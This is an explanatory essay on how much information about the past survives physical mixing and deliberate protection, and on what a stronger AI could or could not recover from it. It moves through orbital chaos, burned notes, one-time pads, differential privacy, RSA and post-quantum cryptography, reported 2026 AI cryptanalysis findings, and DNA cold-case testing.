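Some quantities survive chaos and mixing because they change slowly or not at all. If the water tank is perfectly insulated, its average temperature is the same today as it was a year ago, although the one-centimetre ripples disappeared within minutes. Stirring milk into coffee destroys the shape of the swirl but leaves the amount of milk measurable.

Astronomers can work out a planet's rough orbit much further back than its exact position. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) contrasts the Lyapunov time, over which a small error grows about 2.7-fold, of about 5 million years with an estimate that Mercury's orbit has a 50% chance of becoming unstable within 30 to 40 billion years. Astronomers can't calculate where Mercury was in its orbit 200 million years ago, but they can be almost certain that it was orbiting the Sun, and of roughly how far out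 it was.

To study the finer details of the orbits that far back, Laskar (2008), in *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System*, calculated 1,001 histories from almost identical starting points and described how often each kind of orbit occurred. These frequencies show which orbits are likely, but not which ones the planets actually followed.

A much stronger AI would change some of the terms in these formulas far more than others.

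| Term | What a much stronger AI could do |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov time, *T* | Nothing for a given quantity, though it could look for related quantities that change more slowly |
| Error in measuring the present, *ε* | Reduce it with better instruments and analysis, but a millionfold reduction adds only about 14 Lyapunov times |
| Tolerable error, *Δ* | Nothing, because it depends on the question. Accepting a tenfold larger error adds 2.3 Lyapunov times |
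| Rate at which heat spreads, *κ* | Nothing |
| Width of the ripple, in *k* | Nothing, but a ripple twice as wide is recoverable for four times as long |
| Forecast error, *σ*f | Reduce it with a better model, which matters most where readings are scarce |
| Error of an old reading, *σ*r | Correct a barometer that always read too high, but not a random slip in a single reading |
| Number of old readings | Increase it greatly by finding and transcribing them |

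Adding more old readings would probably improve the reanalysis most. Slivinski and colleagues report that there may be millions of pressure readings that nobody has yet scanned or typed up, and the reanalysis's errors generally fall as the number of readings rises. An AI that can read a merchant's ledger from 1758 can presumably read a ship's log from 1888. With enough logs, it might work out how hard the wind blew in a particular harbour during the blizzard. It would have little chance of reconstructing a single gust, because a few pressure readings a day carry almost no information about gusts.

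## Is information about the past ever lost for good?

According to Scientific American's *Inside the black hole information paradox*, physics never destroys information, and a burned book is in principle as readable as the original if someone analyses the ashes, smoke and flames. This can be true even though nobody can recover a pendulum's swing twenty minutes later, because the universe as a whole can contain information that an investigator cannot measure.

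### The burned note

Aaronson imagines someone who burns the only paper with their secrets on it. No technology anyone can seriously envision could recover them. But he can't rule out that a civilization in the very far future might do it, because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible.

Reversible here means that if every atom and ray of light that left the fire retraced its path, they would form the written page again. So a note with "yes" written on it must leave different remains from a note with "no" written on it. If both left exactly the same smoke, ash and light, reversing that state could produce only one of the notes.

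This also qualifies the point about the chessboard. A board set up for a new game looks the same whoever won the last one, but the exact motions of the molecules in the room would differ.

A commenter on Aaronson's post points out that an investigator could measure the remains of a burned note and run the fire backwards in a simulation, without physically reassembling the paper. Aaronson agrees, but thinks that detectors good enough for this would in practice amount to complete control over everything in the region. The detectors would also have to be running while the note burned, because the light leaves at once and the smoke soon after. An AI built in 2050 therefore couldn't use this method on a note burned today unless the detectors were already in place.

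### How much of the smoke would be enough?

Any real investigator would have incomplete measurements, and the example of the 100 scrambled facts showed that these may be of little use. According to Aaronson's counting argument, if *N* unknown bits have mixed thoroughly, an observer needs almost *N* bits of information about them to recover any particular bit.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each either went to a meeting or stayed away. An investigator learns that Ann and Bob did the same thing, and that Bob and Cat did different things. That reduces eight possibilities to two: either Ann and Bob went without Cat, or Cat went alone. The investigator now has two of the three bits of information needed to work out who went, but still has no idea whether any particular person did. A third clue, that an odd number of people went, settles all three cases at once, because it means Cat went alone.

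Each of these clues is a parity equation, which gives only whether the number of people in some group who went is odd or even. Thorough mixing leaves an observer with something like a set of parity equations about randomly chosen groups. An observer with *M* independent equations can combine them in 2^*M* ways, and each combination gives the parity of a different group. There are 2^*N* possible groups, and only one of them consists of Ann alone. The chance that the observer can work out what Ann did is therefore about

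2^*M* / 2^*N* = 2^(*M* − *N*)

With 100 unknown bits and 90 independent equations relating them, the chance of guessing all the bits correctly is about 1 in 1,000. With 95 equations it is 1 in 32, and with 99 it is about even.

For the burned note, *N* is enormous, because the smoke mixes with air whose molecules were already moving in unknown ways. Describing every molecule in a cubic metre of air takes roughly 10²⁷ bits. Even if the note said only "yes" or "no", an investigator would need nearly all of those bits to recover the answer. Someone who knew the writer well might guess it, but the smoke would not help them.

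The argument assumes thorough mixing, which fire doesn't always cause. The Herculaneum scrolls were also burned, but people can read them because the heat charred the papyrus without moving the ink.

Quantum mechanics changes the threshold. Aaronson cites work by the physicists Patrick Hayden and John Preskill showing that an observer learns almost nothing about any of the original qubits, the quantum version of bits, until measuring at least half of all the qubits that took part in the mixing. For a fire, those qubits include the ones in the air, the walls and the light that left through the window.

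### Heat that leaves the Earth

Much of what takes part in the mixing leaves Earth. In *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past* (2009), the IBM physicist Charles Bennett compares how much information the planet radiates away with how much it stores. Everything warm gives off infrared radiation, and some of it escapes into space. He estimates that this carries away about 10³⁰ bits a year from each square metre of the Earth's surface. He puts the amount captured in the arrangement of atoms in newly formed rock at about 10²² bits, though multiplying out his own figures gives nearer 10²³. So at least ten million times as much information leaves as the rocks could keep.

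Radiation that escapes into space travels at the speed of light, so nobody on Earth can catch up with it. The information it carries still exists, but no AI on Earth could use it, however intelligent.

Bennett shows a 1965 photograph of small craters that raindrops left in the dried mud of a Las Vegas riverbed. Rain washed the craters away a few days later, but people know where those drops fell because somebody took the picture. He thinks the same information about ordinary, unrecorded rain has left the Earth. He contrasts this with the gold rings that Venetians dropped into their lagoon every year for centuries to symbolize the city's marriage to the sea. Nobody knows where the rings are, but their positions are still recorded in the mud. He isn't sure whether Sappho's lost poems are still recorded somewhere on Earth.

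A mirror in space could return some of the information that has left Earth in old television broadcasts and in light that hasn't yet turned into heat, such as sunlight reflected from the ground. Bennett points out that an object in space might even reflect a signal back by accident. Heat radiation is much less promising, because recovering any one fact from it would mean sending back so much of it that the Earth would badly overheat.

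He also considers whether rocks might hold an unnoticed record of everything, but thinks they probably hold none that could be read. Rock does have the capacity, since a video of the Earth's whole surface, sharp to a millimetre and a thousandth of a second, would need only about 10¹⁶ bits per square metre a year. But the rock receives only a small share of the information, which is so thoroughly scrambled that a small share reveals almost nothing.

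Some people think escaping heat could hide a secret from a future AI. One suggestion is to write the secret down in a sealed room, vaporize the room, and let the vapour cool under the night sky. That would make the paper impossible to reconstruct, but the writer would still remember the secret and might act on it.

Bennett thinks that once the last trace of where a raindrop fell has left the Earth, people here have little justification for believing that it fell in one place rather than another. This conclusion depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics, and he calls his preference a matter of taste. Under any interpretation, an investigator on Earth could no longer find out where the raindrop fell.

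### Copies in light

Losing most of the evidence matters much less when every small part of it contains the answer. Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how many copies of an object's location sunlight makes as it scatters off the object. Each copy is a separate batch of light that alone is enough to show where the object is. For a grain of dust a thousandth of a millimetre across, they estimated about 100 million copies after a millionth of a second.

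The number of copies grows in proportion to time, so after one second there would be about 100 trillion. An observer who caught only a millionth of that light would still have 100 million copies. A tiny fraction of the light is therefore enough, unlike with the mixed bits, where even 90% of the information was almost useless.

The light carries copies only if more of it comes from some directions than from others. Bennett gives the example of a pottery kiln, where the pots are hard to see by the kiln's own even glow but show up clearly when light shines in from outside.

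The figure of 100 million is rough, because Riedel and Zurek's formula is for objects much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and a grain that size is too large for it. Strasberg (2026) adds in *Redundant Records of the Past* that in calculations like theirs, the information is in the light's phase (the timing of its waves), where differences this small are virtually undetectable to the eye. But he doesn't dispute that light carries many copies. Larger objects, such as a frog or a flower, also affect the light's brightness and colour, which eyes and cameras can easily detect.

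Copies can also disappear. In *The rise and fall of redundancy in decoherence and quantum Darwinism*, Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2012) simulated a particle whose state left a record in 16 others. At first, an observer could learn the state from any few of the 16. But the 16 also affected one another, about a hundred times more weakly than the first particle affected them, and this gradually mixed up their records. After that, an observer needed almost half of them to learn anything about the state.

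Light rays pass through each other without mixing, so the copies in them can last indefinitely in empty space. Air molecules collide constantly, so copies in air don't last long. Light that stays on Earth doesn't either, because it soon hits something and most of it turns into heat, unless it reaches an eye, film or a sensor first. The most durable copies are therefore usually those leaving the Solar System.

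### Do events leave more traces than anyone needs?

David Lewis's claim that the past leaves a surplus of evidence covers far more than light. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he imagines that President Nixon presses the nuclear button in his last days in office, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets. There is no war, yet the world is different in many small ways. Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, there is less gin in his bottle, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warmer, and light carrying an image of his finger has gone out of the window.

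Removing every trace of an event would take a separate miracle for each kind of trace. Lewis concluded that many different combinations of traces are probably each enough to establish what happened. He was explaining why the future seems to depend on the present in a way that the past doesn't. His argument requires only that the traces exist, and he accepted that most of them would be too small, scattered or complicated for any human detective to read.

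In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, Cleland (2002) used Lewis's idea to defend geologists and palaeontologists against the charge that they can't test their theories. A few pieces of glass are enough to show that a window broke, and a criminal who wipes away one footprint still has to remove all the others. Cleland argued that because there are so many traces, researchers have a good chance of finding a "smoking gun" that clearly favours one explanation over its rivals.

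Derek Turner replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* that this doesn't follow, because researchers may have a surplus of traces and still be unable to choose between rival accounts. He is right. The smoke from the burned note might determine every word, but someone with only a thermometer and a jar of ash couldn't recover the words from it.

The laws of nature and a few traces may also not be enough to fix the past. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that Lewis's analysis often fails for irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. If we move a few molecules in the fried egg very slightly and calculate backwards using only the laws, we get a past in which nobody cracked the egg and it warmed up by itself. Everyone who reads a trace rules this out by assuming that the past was more orderly than the present, and a superhuman AI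 would have to do the same.

### When copying keeps up with errors

The point that Sober and Steel make about descendants, that many copies can make up for the information lost along each line, helps to put the dispute in numbers. Mathematicians have worked out exactly how much copying this takes in the simplest case, a yes-or-no fact where both kinds of mistake are equally likely. If each copy is wrong with probability *e*, and people make *b* new copies from every old one, some information about the original survives indefinitely only if

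*b*(1 − 2*e*)² > 1

Suppose that every clerk's copy goes to two new clerks, who each make a mistake one time in ten. The last generation of clerks will always have some information about the original, because 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.1)² is 1.28, which is above the threshold of 1. If they make a mistake one time in five, the result is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.2)², or 0.72, and the information fades away. After 30 rounds there would be about a billion copies, which together would carry less than a ten-thousandth of a bit about the original.

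So a large number of traces doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the event. Recovery also depends on how much error enters before the traces separate. A hundred clerks who each copied the original directly would preserve it far better than this billion.

How much information survives also depends on the kind of process. Sober and Steel show that evidence about the past is weakest when natural selection would have pushed a population to the same result from almost any starting point. Whales and fish both have fins, but this is poor evidence that they are related, because fins are useful to any animal that swims. Darwin thought shared features with no use were better evidence of common ancestry.

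### A spoken sentence and a large explosion

About 66 million years ago, a huge asteroid hit the Earth around the time the dinosaurs died out. The evidence it left fits what Lewis and Cleland would expect. Cleland lists iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust; quartz deformed by shock; droplets of glass from molten rock; gas from space trapped in carbon molecules; and soot at tens of thousands of times the normal level. No other known event would produce all of these. She argues that even without the iridium, scientists would still have excellent grounds for believing in the impact.

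The traces formed separately and then hardly changed, so the decay that Sober and Steel describe has had little effect on them. A glass droplet in a layer of rock, for example, came directly from the impact rather than through a series of copies. But Turner's objection still applies to the details. The iridium and quartz establish that an asteroid struck, but they can't show which animal died first. If light from the impact ever carried that information, that light is now 66 million light years away.

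Suppose two people are alone in a closed room and one of them says a sentence that nobody records. Lewis could point to traces in the air, the walls and both people's brains. The air doesn't help recover the sentence, because the pressure waves die away within seconds and the molecules go on colliding. The walls absorb the light reflected from the speaker's lips and turn it into heat. That leaves what the two people remember and what they do because of what was said.

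If the listener described the conversation in a letter that evening, an AI that found the letter might recover the gist of it, though probably not the exact words. If the listener told the story for forty years before anyone wrote it down, each retelling would be another chance for error. If neither of them ever thought of the sentence again, there is no trace on Earth that could settle what was said, which is what Cleland calls a smoking gun. An AI might know both speakers well enough to guess what they talked about, but it couldn't check its guess.

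The asteroid is easier to investigate mainly because it left many durable traces. The size of an event doesn't by itself determine how much evidence survives. After a minute, a shout in a closed room leaves hardly more trace in the air than a whisper, but a raindrop can make a crater in mud that hardens into rock and lasts for hundreds of millions of years. Strasberg cites an estimate that between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* left a fossil that people have recovered. Those fossils are plenty of evidence that the species existed, but nearly all the individual animals left nothing that anyone has found.

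### Is it as hard as breaking a code?

Some people compare reconstructing the past to codebreaking. They argue that working out which water molecules in a cup of tea came from the kettle and which from the milk is even harder than finding the key to an encrypted message. If so, an AI that can't break encryption couldn't recover secrets from the physical past either. Others reply that an approximate answer may be much easier to calculate and can still be valuable.

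Comparing a burned note to an encrypted message is misleading about where the difficulty lies. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message usually lacks only the computing power to read it, whereas someone trying to reconstruct a burned note lacks data. Aaronson points out that an observer who knew the final state completely wouldn't need to search through possible pasts, because running the equations backwards would be far more efficient. An observer with too few measurements could search through every possible past and would find that a vast number of them fit, so even an AI that could break every code couldn't recover the note from the smoke.

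Searching is most useful between those extremes, when the observer has only part of the final state and the mixing is incomplete. An AI could then try many possible pasts, calculate what each would have left behind, and keep those that match the surviving traces. It could do something like this with a charred letter on which half the strokes survive. More computing power would help, as it does in breaking codes.

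A nearly correct account of the past is good enough for many of the facts that people care about. For example, someone can work out how much milk is in a cup of tea without tracing individual molecules. This differs from good encryption, where a nearly correct key is as useless as a completely wrong one.

But when facts are mixed as thoroughly as in the parity equations, an approximate answer is no easier to get than an exact one. The investigator who knew that Ann and Bob had done the same thing wasn't close to knowing whether Ann went. Even a rough idea of a burned note's contents would have to come from a source other than the smoke, such as a diary entry in which the writer complained about the same thing the week before.

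## Which protections hold however strong the inference becomes?

Better reasoning can't recover a burned note from its smoke, because too much of the necessary data is inaccessible. People can create the same obstacle on purpose by ensuring that the data an attacker can get don't contain the answer. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, and it holds against unlimited computing power. Most encryption instead provides computational security, which lasts only as long as finding the answer takes too much computation.

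### A message that could mean anything

The oldest protection of the first kind is the one-time pad. Suppose a spy wants to tell a general that an attack will start at DAWN. Both hold the same list of random letters, called the pad. The spy numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25, adds each letter of the message to the next letter of the pad, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
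| Message | D | A | W | N |
| Pad | Q | H | X | M |
| Sent | T | H | T | Z |

The general subtracts the pad and reads DAWN. An enemy who intercepts THTZ and tries every possible pad will find that QHXM gives DAWN, QNBP gives DUSK and GTFM gives NOON. Each of the 456,976 possible four-letter messages fits exactly one pad, and all the pads are equally likely. Even a superhuman AI would therefore learn nothing from THTZ about when the attack will start, except that the message has four letters and so can't be MIDNIGHT.

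Few people use one-time pads because they are inconvenient. The pad has to be as long as all the messages together and reach the other person secretly in advance. It also has to be random. If a program generates the pad from a short key, the result is ordinary encryption, and its security depends on the program.

Above all, nobody may use a pad twice. Suppose the spy encrypts FORT with the same four letters, which gives VVOF. The enemy can subtract THTZ from VVOF, which cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two messages. If the enemy then guesses that the first message was DUSK, the second would be FINQ, which is not a word, but if the guess is DAWN, the second is FORT.

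With only four letters, other pairs of words also fit, but longer messages soon rule them out. A very good reader needs only about one bit per letter to restore English text, so two messages leave about two bits of uncertainty at each position. The difference between the messages supplies up to 4.7 bits per position, more than enough to determine both.

Soviet intelligence reused pages of its one-time pads during the Second World War. In early 1942 the organization that printed the pads was under pressure to produce more, and it printed about 35,000 pages twice. The copies went to different users, so a spy's report and a telegram about trade might be encrypted with the same page. American codebreakers started studying stored Soviet telegrams in 1943, in a project later known as Venona, and soon found signs of the duplicates. Removing the pad's encryption left them with numbers from a codebook,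 which they also had to reconstruct. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner read a message from 1944 that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The work continued until 1980 and helped expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviets details of the bomb.

The codebreakers read at least part of about 3,000 messages, out of hundreds of thousands. They read about half of the 1944 cables of the main Soviet foreign intelligence service, but under 2% of those from 1945, when hardly any duplicate key pages were left. A stronger AI could probably get further with the messages that share a key page. It couldn't read a message whose key page was random and used only once, unless a copy of that page survives in a Moscow archive.

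### Limiting what a total reveals

An organization that wants to publish something useful about its data can't rely on one-time pads, but it can use differential privacy, which adds random errors to published results. The Census Bureau adopted this method after reconstructing records from its own tables.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's record. Let *M* be the procedure that turns the data into a published result, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

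Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

In words, changing one person's record can't make any result more than e^*ε* times as likely. A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives more privacy and less accurate results. For an attacker who already knows everybody else's record, it follows that

odds after ≤ e^*ε* × odds before

Under differential privacy with an epsilon of 1, a published result can multiply an attacker's odds by at most e^ε, or about 2.7, however clever the attacker is. If the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Dan has had treatment for depression, the odds are 1 to 1, and the result can raise them to at most 2.7 to 1, which is 73%. A suspicion of 1% can rise only to 2.7%.

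A simple way to achieve this is to falsify some answers at random. Suppose a survey app asks each employee about treatment, then reports the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. A reported "yes" for Dan is 2.7 times as likely if he had treatment as if he didn't, so it raises a 50% suspicion to 73%. If the firm surveyed 10,000 people and a fifth of them had had treatment, it could correct for the rate of false answers and estimate that share with a typical error of about one percentage point.

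The protection weakens each time someone uses the data again, because the epsilons add up. The table shows how far a 50% suspicion could rise after several releases, each with an epsilon of 1.

| Releases | Total epsilon | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, but the typical privacy loss is also large. If the app asked Dan the same question ten times with fresh randomness, it would typically report about seven true answers and three false ones, which would leave the attacker about 98% sure of his real answer. An organization that wants to publish ten results and keep the 73% limit has to give each an epsilon of 0.1.

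Organizations sometimes choose much larger values of epsilon. The Census Bureau set a total of about 17 for the 2020 census data on people that states used to redraw voting districts. At that value the formula allows a 50% suspicion to rise above 99.9999%, so it guarantees very little on its own. The real protection is probably better than this worst case, but finding out requires trying to attack the data.

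Even a small epsilon doesn't hide facts about the whole population. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that a customer smokes will raise its estimate of his cancer risk, whether or not he took part in the study. Differential privacy limits only what his own record adds. An AI could therefore learn from properly protected statistics how people's tastes relate to their illnesses, then use the tastes somebody has posted publicly to guess at that person's illnesses. Differential privacy also doesn't protect the original records, which the organization still holds and could leak.

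### Data that nobody has

The simplest protection is not to collect the data. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded records from the company behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company could provide only the dates when an account was created and last connected, because it kept almost nothing else. No future AI could work out from those two dates whom the person had written to, but it might still find out from the phones of the people who received the messages.

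Destroying data works however strong the inference becomes, as long as every copy is destroyed. Overwriting a hard disk once is enough to erase it, but a file may also be in a backup, an email attachment or someone's screenshots. If there are 100 copies and each independently has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance that all of them are destroyed is only 37%.

It is also hard to know whether the destruction succeeded, because failing to find a copy is only weak evidence that none exists. Many people who posted on Usenet in the 1980s assumed that their posts had expired within weeks, but Henry Spencer, at the University of Toronto's zoology department, had been saving them on magnetic tape. In 2001 Google put about two million of them online.

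Some systems "delete" data by encrypting it from the start and later destroying only the key. Phones do this when someone resets them, because it takes an instant. If the encrypted data survives, it stays unreadable only until someone can break the encryption.

### Why nobody will try every key

Most encrypted files and messages use a cipher such as AES, the US government's standard since 2001, with a secret key of 128 or 256 bits. An attacker with some readable text to check against could in theory try every key. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) compares the energy needed to search for a 128-bit key to that needed to boil all the water on Earth. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 256-bit key takes 2¹²⁸ times as much.

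An ordinary computer has to use at least *kT* ln 2 of energy to erase one bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Even in deep space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, that is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. If trying a key meant erasing just one bit, trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit keys would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, as much as 25 billion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes.

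Computers that never erase anything could in principle use less energy, but they would still have to try about 10⁷⁷ keys. A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm would need only about the square root of that many steps. At a billion steps a second, that would still take about 10²² years.

A large number of possible keys does not rule out a shortcut that avoids trying them all. In a newspaper cryptogram, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, or 88 bits. Trying every key would be a huge job even for a modern data centre, but people solve these puzzles with pencil and paper by noticing which letters are common. People trust AES because experts have looked for a shortcut for more than 25 years and found nothing practical.

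### Recording now to decrypt later

Another weakness of AES is that both people need the same key. When a browser connects to an online shop it has never visited, the two have to agree on a key while strangers may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, for example, the calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers, and reversing it means finding those primes from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys.

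An eavesdropper can record the whole conversation, including the key exchange, and wait for someone to solve the mathematical problem that protects the key. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already doing this, in a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026).

Better encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an eavesdropper already has. Suppose a hospital's records need to stay secret for 25 years and the hospital takes five years to change systems. Its old encryption then has to resist attack for 30 years, because a message intercepted just before the change must stay secret for another 25.

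In September 2026, people working with AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. The job took ten days and about 30 processor-years, so around 1,100 processors ran at once.

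These records came from better engineering of existing factoring methods. Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring the 896-bit number. At that rate, a million processors would need about a million years. Old 1,024-bit keys are much more vulnerable. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes two ways agents found to reduce the cost of attacking them.

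A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography of any practical key size, using an algorithm Peter Shor discovered in 1994. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the largest number anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21. But the estimated size of the machine needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key has fallen, to below a million error-prone qubits in a 2025 estimate.

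The American standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST had planned to phase out the older systems between 2030 and 2035, on the assumption that the threat would come from quantum computers.

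### The weaknesses found in 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had found flaws in encryption methods the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing software bugs won't remove them. The companies haven't said which systems are affected, but they say NIST's post-quantum standards are not. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

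They had already told the US government. On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST has named no algorithms and that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

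Outsiders have tried to infer the answer from the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the agency told organizations to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones. He concluded that the 256-bit curves, which much of the internet uses, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less confident in drawing conclusions from the same list, because the NSA had recommended the larger curves for years. Schneier then heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken.

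Cryptographers call a system broken if it is weaker than they believed, even if nobody can afford to attack it. Cook reports a rumour that a new method reduces the strength of a 256-bit elliptic curve from 128 bits to 85. That would make an attack trillions of times cheaper, but he estimates it would still cost about $100 million, and possibly as little as $10 million or as much as $1 billion. If each attack recovered only one key, a government might pay that for a minister's conversations but not for an ordinary person's. The cost will probably fall, though, and encrypted conversations recorded today could be decrypted then.

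On 30 November Anthropic published a method by which a quantum computer could attack the kind of structured lattice used in the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that these lattice problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. The attack is currently impractical, however. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The method's advantage over earlier attacks grows with the size of the structured blocks in a lattice, but both standards keep the block size fixed and gain security by adding more blocks.

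CIRG recommends continuing the move away from the older systems, because a quantum computer could break them far more easily. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

### Does AI mathematics change the odds?

All computational security assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, but nobody has proved this for the problems behind any widely used cipher. People trust the assumption mainly because many clever mathematicians have tried to solve these problems and failed, and that record is less reassuring now that AI can find what they missed.

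According to CIRG, OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how quickly the difficulty of the hardest logic puzzles increases with their size. Researchers have since used that work to design attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time for very large lattices.

AI has also proved that some problems are hard. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November that the permanent, a calculation on a table of numbers, cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. Mathematicians had long seen this as a warm-up for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open in early December 2026.

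If every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P = NP), and someone finds a fast enough method, nearly all ordinary encryption will fail and people will have to rely on one-time pads. If P ≠ NP, that still won't prove encryption secure, because it only guarantees that some problems are hard in the worst case, while encryption needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Factoring might also turn out to be easy even if other problems are hard.

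Cryptographers disagree about whether AI makes the new standards more or less trustworthy. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum systems are newer and less studied, which should leave more for an AI to find. Valsorda is reassured that the labs have evidently attacked the new standards and found nothing worse than an impractical method. Goldwasser also thinks such attacks make cryptography stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026), though she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

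A rough calculation shows how Schneier could be right to worry about a system that only people have examined, and Valsorda could also be right that a failed AI attack is good news. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has a practical flaw, and that human experts would find such a flaw half the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 11%. If an AI that would find 90% of the remaining flaws also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But outsiders can make this calculation only if they know how thoroughly the AI searched, which is why CIRG has asked the labs to publish failed attacks too. A later AI may also find flaws of a kind that today's models would always miss.

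Keeping the research secret will help only briefly. Schneier says OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on codebreaking, and he expects this to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up.

### Going around the mathematics

Attackers seldom need to break a cipher. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches. Anyone who controls the sender's or the recipient's phone can read an encrypted message there, before it leaves or after it arrives.

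EncroChat sold encrypted phones that were popular with drug traffickers. In 2020 French police sent malware to the phones through the company's own update system and copied the messages without breaking the encryption. European police forces eventually collected more than 100 million messages and arrested over 6,500 people.

Good design can limit the damage from a stolen key. Signal uses a new key for every message and erases the old ones, so someone who seizes a phone can't use it to decrypt traffic they recorded last year. But if the owner never deleted last year's conversation, it is still on their phone and on the other person's.

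## Could people be held to account later for what they do today?

Police sometimes solve a crime decades later because somebody kept the evidence and a new method made it useful. Some people hope AI will expose other hidden wrongdoing, such as bribery, in the same way, while others fear what else it will expose. DNA testing is a good precedent for judging both the hope and the fear, since investigators have been re-examining old samples for more than thirty years.

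### Old cases reopened

After a sexual assault, American hospitals collect swabs in a "rape kit". Police left many thousands of these kits untested. A federal programme, SAKI, now helps police test them, and its *National Sexual Assault Kit Initiative* gives the results so far.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Kits tested to completion | over 100,000 |
| DNA profiles added to the national database | over 40,000 |
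| Database matches | over 20,000 |
| Cases charged | over 3,000 |
| Convictions | over 1,600 |

There has been about one conviction for every twelve matches. Some cases are still open, and a match may lead only to another unsolved crime, to someone who has died, or to someone who can no longer legally be prosecuted.

*5 Lessons Learned from Decades of Sexual Assault Kit Testing* (2026), by Bode Technology, a company that sells DNA testing, describes a 1994 kit from Washington State. The police had considered the case unprovable, but when a laboratory finally tested the kit, the DNA matched evidence from a 1979 murder in California.

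The US national DNA database had aided 1,573 investigations by the end of 2000 and about 680,000 by February 2024, according to figures compiled in *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025* (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2025). *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* (Tjader, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that genetic genealogy, which finds people through their relatives' DNA, had solved more than 1,600 publicized cases worldwide by 2025, including both crimes and unidentified bodies.

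Old DNA samples can also clear people who were wrongly convicted. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice has documented 455 DNA exonerations in the United States. More than 100 involved false confessions, nearly all of which contained details that prosecutors had argued only the culprit could know. *Five Facts About DNA Testing and Wrongful Convictions in 2026* (Kothari, 2026) gives a total of over 600, probably because it includes every exoneration to which DNA contributed.

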